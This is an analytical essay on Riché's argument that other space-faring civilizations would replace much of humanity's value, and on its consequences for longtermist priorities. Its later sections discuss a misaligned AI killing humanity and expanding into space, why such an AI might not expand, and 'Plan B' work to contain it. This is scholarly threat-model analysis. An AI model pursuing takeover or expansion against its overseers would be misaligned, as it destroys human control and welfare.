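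The result depends on what you want as well as on controlling copies. Armstrong (2011) argued in *Anthropic decision theory* that most puzzles of this kind leave out information needed for a decision, such as whether the agents are selfish or selfless. In Cook's results, a total utilitarian who counts copies should almost certainly bet on a universe with other expanding civilizations, about 40 per reachable universe. An average utilitarian, who wants to raise the average well-being of everyone who exists, should put 89% of the weight on our being alone in the observable universe, using Cook's balanced assumptions. Our civilization has little effect on the average in a universe with many civilizations.

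Cook adds that some proposals for ethics in an infinite universe resemble the average view. If one of these is right, the infinite universe that contains the copies may also remove the reason to bet on crowded worlds.

Interactions between civilizations could change the weights too. In one of Cook's models, civilizations may fight over their whole region, with the winner taking everything it could have reached and the others losing all they have. Crowded worlds are then less valuable, because fighting wastes resources. If such conflict is likely enough, even a total utilitarian should bet that there are no neighbours. Trade has the opposite effect, and if the gains from it are large enough, an average utilitarian should bet on having neighbours.

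### Choosing under uncertainty about decision theory

Riché argues that people who are unsure between CDT and EDT should mostly act as EDT recommends, because CDT hardly affects an act's expected value when they have enough exact copies. Suppose you have a million exact copies and give EDT a probability of only 1%. If an act secures one galaxy, EDT contributes 1% of a million, or 10,000 galaxies, to its expected value, and CDT contributes 0.99 galaxies.

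Riché admits that this reasoning is not fully rigorous. It assumes that we can add a galaxy under one theory to a galaxy under the other, so that the theory under which we have more influence determines what we should do. By the same reasoning, in an infinite universe even a one-in-a-billion probability of EDT would be enough for EDT to determine what we should do. Many people would reject the method for that reason.

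An alternative is to give each decision theory influence in proportion to its probability, regardless of how much is at stake under it. With equal probabilities, the saturation figure would be at most about 67% on Cook's distribution and 33% on Finnveden's. Uncertainty about decision theory would then reduce the figure substantially.

### The objection to SIA

A well-known objection to SIA comes from Bostrom's story of the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists plan an experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. Most people find this absurd. Finnveden's calculation similarly uses SIA to make overlap between civilizations almost certain without new astronomical evidence.

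Another strange consequence of SIA is that we are almost certainly in a short-lived computer simulation, because simulated copies of us could greatly outnumber the rest. A commenter pointed this out in the online discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk report, and Cook agreed. Cook's weighting for total utilitarians avoids this problem by counting only copies whose civilizations go on to spread through space, since the others have much less influence on the future.

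Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, applied ADT to the Presumptuous Philosopher. Under ADT, the philosopher keeps even odds between the theories but still bets heavily on the more populous one if the aim is to maximize total value. This answers objections to the philosopher's certainty but not objections to the bet itself, which Riché's figures depend on.

ADT can also favour a crowded universe more strongly than SIA does. In a comment on Finnveden's post, Armstrong compared a theory in which life is certain to arise on Earth and arises nowhere else with one in which every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one, because it makes our existence more likely. ADT with total utilitarianism favours the second, if the inhabitants of other planets reason as we do.

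### Whether more uncertainty raises the figure

Riché argues that uncertainty about density supports the saturation premise, but this holds only if the range of possible densities includes one civilization per reachable universe. In the simple model, if we were sure that D = 0.01, others would take 0.5% of humanity's share. Moving 1% of the probability to D = 10 would raise that figure to about 51% if copies count, but it would stay below 1% under CDT.

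But more uncertainty can also lower the figure. If we were sure that D = 10, the figure would be almost 100%. If we instead gave equal probabilities to 0.1, 10 and 1,000, the Fermi observation would nearly rule out 1,000, and the possibility that D = 0.1 would bring the figure down to about 92%.

If we give every factor of ten in D the same probability over a very wide range, exclude densities at which aliens would probably have arrived, and weight worlds by the copies they contain, the simple model gives about 79%. Extending the range further towards emptier worlds barely changes this figure, because those worlds contain too few copies to matter. Ignorance about density therefore supports a high saturation figure, but only for those who already accept the weighting by copies.

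### Resource decay and a later species on Earth

Even if others reach the galaxies we would have taken, they may arrive later and find less there, because stars will have burned more of their fuel. Riché guesses that the delay could be anything from zero to 40 billion years or more. He gives a 50% chance that the main resources are dark energy, dark matter, or free hydrogen and helium, which decay little or slowly. He gives another 20% chance that Earth produces a second space-faring civilization, which would make the delay short. In the remaining 30% of cases, he assumes a loss of about 20%. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 20% = 6%, which reduces the saturation figure from 84% to 79%.

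The 20% figure is based on an average delay of 20 billion years and a lifetime of 100 billion years for orange dwarfs, stars slightly smaller than the Sun. Their lifetime is only 15 to 30 billion years in Cook's report. At 30 billion, they would lose two thirds of their energy during the same delay, and the saturation figure would fall to about 67%. Riché's 50% is also generous, since nobody knows how to use dark energy or dark matter. But he notes that if we weight futures by the resources they contain, the futures where these are usable get most of the weight, and the correction becomes much smaller.

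The saturation figure could be higher if another intelligent species evolved on Earth after humanity and expanded into space. Earth should remain habitable for another one to two billion years, so this might happen if humanity died out but complex life survived. The loss would then come mainly from the delay. By Finnveden's figures, a civilization that starts expanding ten billion years from now could reach 15% of the volume we can reach now, which suggests a loss of roughly a fifth for a delay of one billion years.

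The possibility of a successor would raise the saturation figure even if the rest of the universe were empty, and it matters most where that figure is otherwise low. Ignoring the delay, a 20% chance of a successor would raise Riché's 84% to about 87%, but the 1% under CDT to about 21%.

The chance of a successor to humanity depends on why civilizations are rare. If the hard steps were the origin of life and of complex cells, the species that survived human extinction would already be past them. If the hard step was the evolution of intelligence, one or two billion years would probably not be long enough for it to happen again.

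## Whether others would use the resources as well, and what follows for AI risk

The saturation figure measures only how much of humanity's share of resources other civilizations would take. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that they would use those resources about as well as we would.

### The case for similarity

Riché starts from the presumption that humanity is typical, known as the Mediocrity Principle. He argues that our extensive knowledge of humanity gives us little reason to revise this presumption, because nobody knows how the traits of a founding species affect what its descendants do billions of years later. Suppose we learned that humans are unusually cooperative. If this trait had a 52% chance of making the far future 50% better and a 48% chance of making it 50% worse, we should raise our estimate of humanity's value by only 2%.

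Riché also argues that the founders who most influence how a civilization expands are more alike than the huge range of possible minds would suggest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrated that range in 2008 with an imaginary species whose passion was sorting pebbles into correct heaps. Riché considers only the influential founders and weights them by the resources their descendants will take. These founders come from the winning side of successive contests between biochemistries, planets, species, regions, states, companies and finally individuals.

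Competition at each stage narrows the range of civilizations likely to get the resources. If life based on carbon and water produces civilizations a thousand times as often as any other kind, those civilizations will take most of the resources, even if many other kinds exist. Planets that are too small lose their atmospheres, and planets that are too large have atmospheres that block the light. The first species to reach space probably lives on land, can grip objects, and has members that learn from each other. Within that species, Riché expects states and companies that value science and economic freedom to get ahead.

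Values may converge too. On any planet, natural selection would tend to link pleasure to food and reproduction, and suffering to injury and starvation. Cooperation can evolve through a few known mechanisms, such as helping relatives, returning favours and building a reputation. Large projects everywhere also need ways to deal with cheats and free riders. Civilizations that cooperate poorly are more likely to destroy themselves before they expand.

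Riché calls this a shallow review and says it leaves out the arguments against similarity. One weakness is that Earth provides the only example of the later contests, so Riché's account of who wins them largely describes who won here. The contests also select for ability more than for good values. A desire for power may help in many of them, but two founders who share it could want to use a galaxy's resources in very different ways.

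Still, the appeals to ignorance and to selection support each other. Similarity fails only if humanity's founders differ from those of other civilizations and we can predict how the difference will affect the far future. Someone who doubts that the contests make founders alike can still think we have no idea which founders would do better.

Riché guesses that other civilizations would create 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as ours. The 50% interval runs from 0.90 to 1.05 times our value, and the 80% interval from 0.25 to 2 times. Riché uses 90%, the bottom of the narrower interval, in later calculations. Multiplying it by the saturation figure of 84%, which assumes that we control our exact copies, gives about 75% as the share of humanity's value that would survive its extinction. The ends of the wider interval would give 21% and 168%, and the higher figure would mean that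 more value is created if humanity goes extinct.

### Objections to similarity

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our descendants to share the considered preferences of people today, including concern for the welfare of sentient beings. If so, the possibility that others will settle space is a reason to keep humanity alive, because those others are less likely to have these values.

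How much this matters depends partly on whose preferences count. A commenter on Riché's final post asked whether "alignment" there could still mean alignment with human values. Riché answered that if an impartial person values some things only because humans value them, that person should also value other things only because aliens value them. By that reasoning, sharing our particular tastes gives humans no advantage. Aliens might still not care about the welfare of sentient beings, which an impartial person may also think important.

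*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum in March 2025, included other objections. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, found similarity implausible because we have some control over humanity's future and none over the aliens' future. Riché replied that the hypothesis compares expected value, not how much we can change it. Two lottery tickets can have the same expected payout even if you can improve the odds of only one of them.

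MacAskill developed the point about control. He was sympathetic to the Mediocrity Principle, and said the possibility of aliens had long been one of his reasons for favouring work on the quality of the future. But suppose that Earth's civilization would create value V, and that people could raise this to V+ by working together, or lower it to V−. Assigning V to the aliens, rather than V+ or V−, then seems arbitrary. MacAskill argued that if we can change our own prospects that much, we can reasonably believe they are quite a bit better or worse than those of a random civilization.

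Riché answered that this is probably not a big issue as long as V, V+ and V− differ by less than about 1%. Larger differences might arise only when we become much more certain about the effects of our actions, for example if we were choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI.

This answer may be right about one person's influence, but MacAskill was asking what everyone could achieve together. If everyone together could improve the future by less than 1%, the case for working on alignment is weak. Suppose that Earth has a 75% chance of producing a space-faring civilization, and that other civilizations would replace 75% of its value if it never arose. Raising the chance to 78% would then do as much good as making that civilization 1% better. Riché can recommend alignment work over preventing extinction only if people can improve the future by more than 1%, and in that case MacAskill's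 objection applies.

MacAskill also asked whether the argument could reduce the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten. Riché agreed that on current estimates it could not, and the 75% figure implies a factor of four. If the future is as large as longtermists think, a quarter of its value is still enormous. The argument therefore affects how longtermists should choose between projects, but gives them no reason to be indifferent to extinction. Nearly every kind of extinction being considered would also kill a great many people who already exist, as David Manheim pointed out in the same discussion, and the existence of aliens would not make up for their deaths.

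### What survival is worth in Riché's model

Riché's final post combines these judgments in a simple formula for the expected value of the future:

U = S·a + (1 − S)·C

S is the chance that Earth produces a space-faring civilization, and a is the chance that it is aligned. An aligned civilization scores 1 and a misaligned one scores 0. If Earth produces no space-faring civilization, others create value C in the region that ours would have taken. Riché sets C at 0.75a, which assumes that other civilizations have about the same chance of being aligned as ours.

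In the optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of succeeding at alignment and is certain to expand if it succeeds. If it fails, a civilization from Earth still has a 50% chance of expanding. S is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, a is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, and C is 0.5.

The marginal value of survival is a − C, because each time Earth produces a space-faring civilization, we gain a and lose C, the value others would have created instead. That is 0.17 if C is 0.5, compared with 0.67 if there were no others. Raising S by one percentage point would therefore add 0.0017 to the expected value of the future instead of 0.0067.

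MacAskill's objection changes these numbers. If people on Earth raise a to 0.9 and the aliens' prospects stay the same, survival is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, more than twice as much as before. Work on alignment therefore makes preventing extinction more valuable. If a fell below 0.5, survival would have a negative value in the model, because others would be expected to use the resources better.

The result also depends on whether our success is evidence about the aliens' success. If their prospects rose in proportion to ours, C would rise to 0.675 and survival would be worth only about 0.23. Riché's model assumes our choices are uncorrelated with those of other civilizations in our reachable universe. But Riché argues elsewhere in the series that our choices are correlated with those of our approximate copies, some of whom could live in that region.

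In the pessimistic scenario, humanity has only a 1% chance of aligning AI. This makes S about 0.5, a about 0.02 and C about 0.015, so survival is worth 0.005 instead of 0.02. The reduction is again 75%, because Riché assumes that other civilizations find alignment just as hard. That assumption is reasonable if alignment is hard because of the nature of AI. If it is hard because of human politics or carelessness, other civilizations may do much better than we would, and C could be larger than a.

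### AI catastrophes with and without expansion

Whether other civilizations can use the resources after an AI catastrophe depends on whether the AI expands into space. If an AI kills everyone and never leaves Earth, other civilizations can still settle the region and create an expected value of 0.5 in the optimistic scenario. If a misaligned AI kills everyone and then expands, it takes the region and the value is 0. The possibility of other civilizations therefore reduces the expected loss from extinction caused by nuclear war, pandemics or an AI that doesn't expand. A misaligned AI that expands does more damage than it would in an empty universe, because it also displaces other civilizations.

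An earlier EA Forum post, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, drew a similar distinction between rogue AI and disasters involving biotechnology or nanotechnology. A commenter there used Finnveden's rounded figures to calculate that preventing a misaligned AI from expanding would be about three times as good as preventing extinction, assuming that aliens are as good as humans and that the AI's civilization is worth nothing. Riché's numbers give a ratio of four, because replacing expansion by a misaligned AI with an average space-faring civilization from Earth gains 0.67, while replacing extinction with one gains 0.17.

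Another commenter argued that leaving room for aliens could make sense even if their values differ from ours. If our choices are correlated with those of distant agents, leaving resources to civilizations unlike ours is evidence that agents elsewhere will leave resources to civilizations that share our values. This argument relies on a much broader kind of correlation than that between exact copies.

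Tremlett's participants disagreed about how likely intelligent life from Earth is to die out without expanding into space. One, posting as finm, put the chance that it all dies out this century at much less than 1%, and struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors. MacAskill thought it more useful to ask whether an event this century could make such extinction inevitable, for example by killing humans and most other mammals so that no technological species ever evolved again. He put the chance of such an event at roughly 1% to 5%.

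Riché gives several reasons why an AI might destroy humanity without then expanding. Destroying humanity is easier than destroying it and surviving, because AI may be able to do the intellectual work needed for an attack before it can do the physical work needed to maintain itself. Conflicts between AIs may also move so fast that none of them has time to think well. Finally, developers may train AIs not to care about their own survival or long-term influence, although a misaligned AI might not have learned this.

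These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't support the 50% that Riché assumes in both scenarios. If finm is right, nearly all AI catastrophes are the kind that aliens make worse, and the discount applies mainly to a small risk from pandemics and nuclear war.

The discount could still affect how funders divide their money. Riché calculates that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, gave 4.0% of its 2024 grant money to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to work on risks from advanced AI. But there are also reasons to prevent pandemics that are unrelated to distant galaxies. MacAskill noted that US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that price, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country. Other participants doubted that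 a figure meant for small risks could be applied to this case.

John asked Riché whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting another civilization take over. Riché answered that it would be far worse, because an alien civilization, like humanity, still has a chance of aligning its AI, whereas a misaligned AI means that chance has been lost. Some alien civilizations will also lose control of their AI, and C includes them, but alien civilizations still average 0.5 in the optimistic scenario.

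### Plan B

Riché concludes that longtermists should give more weight to "Plan B" work, which tries to improve what happens if alignment fails. One aim is to make a misaligned AI less likely to settle space. In the model, if the universe is otherwise empty, the outcome scores 0 whether or not a misaligned AI expands, so preventing expansion achieves nothing. If others would use the resources, preventing expansion raises the score from 0 to 0.5.

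The final post was originally called *Longtermist Implications of the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, with a subtitle about lowering the priority of extinction risk. Its current title is only about the importance of keeping a misaligned AI from becoming space-faring.

The table shows Riché's results for the optimistic scenario. Each figure is the value gained per unit of probability that the work shifts.

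| Aim of the work | If nobody else would use the resources | If others would replace 75% of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Make Earth more likely to produce a space-faring civilization | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Make a misaligned AI less likely to expand | 0 | 0.50 |
| Make a space-faring civilization from Earth more likely to be aligned | 1 | 1 |

Some probabilities are harder to shift than others, so Riché also considers a version in which equal effort multiplies the odds by the same factor. The effort that raises one probability from 50% to 60% would then raise another from 1% to about 1.5%. With the 75% replacement figure, this version gives 0.03 for survival, 0.12 for Plan B and 0.22 for alignment.

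However, these figures omit two conditions. Plan B matters only if alignment fails, which is 50% likely in this scenario, and alignment matters only if Earth produces a space-faring civilization, which is 75% likely. Including both conditions reduces the value of Plan B to 0.06 and that of alignment work to 0.17. The order stays the same, but Plan B is worth only about a third as much as alignment work, instead of more than half.

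It is also unclear how anyone would carry out Plan B. Riché suggests training AIs from the start towards the goals we would want a misaligned AI to have, and replacing these goals later if the AI turns out to accept correction. But failing at alignment suggests that we had little control over the AI's goals in the first place. Riché quotes Finnveden making a similar point, that if AIs disempower humanity despite being trained not to, their developers evidently did not control the AIs' values very well. Plan B works only if developers can make an AI uninterested in space but cannot align it.

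Riché also speculates that some safety work could lose value if it mainly prevents extinction without making an eventual space-faring civilization more likely to be aligned.

### If a misaligned AI is not worth zero

The case for Plan B depends heavily on the score of 0 for a misaligned AI that expands. Riché chose this score as a middle position. According to his notes, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt have argued that such an AI might create positive value, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have raised the possibility of negative value.

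Participants in the symposium were similarly split. MacAskill thought there was at least an 80% chance that there would be many conscious AIs if AI took over, and he was sympathetic to the Mediocrity Principle, including when applied to civilizations built by AI. Greg Colbourn, a donor to a campaign for a global moratorium on AI, expected a single AI that would not be conscious and would value nothing humans value.

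Changing the score for a misaligned expansion affects both sides of the comparison, because misaligned AI also runs some of the civilizations that would replace ours. The next table varies this score for both aliens and us, while keeping the optimistic scenario and the 75% replacement figure.

| Value of a misaligned expansion | Value others create if Earth does not expand | Value of survival | Value of keeping a misaligned AI from expanding |
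|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Between the top and bottom rows, the value of survival changes little, but the value of Plan B falls by 86%. Plan B's value reaches zero when a misaligned expansion is worth two thirds as much as an aligned one. Above that ratio, keeping the AI on Earth would do harm, because the AI would on average use the resources better than the civilizations that replaced it.
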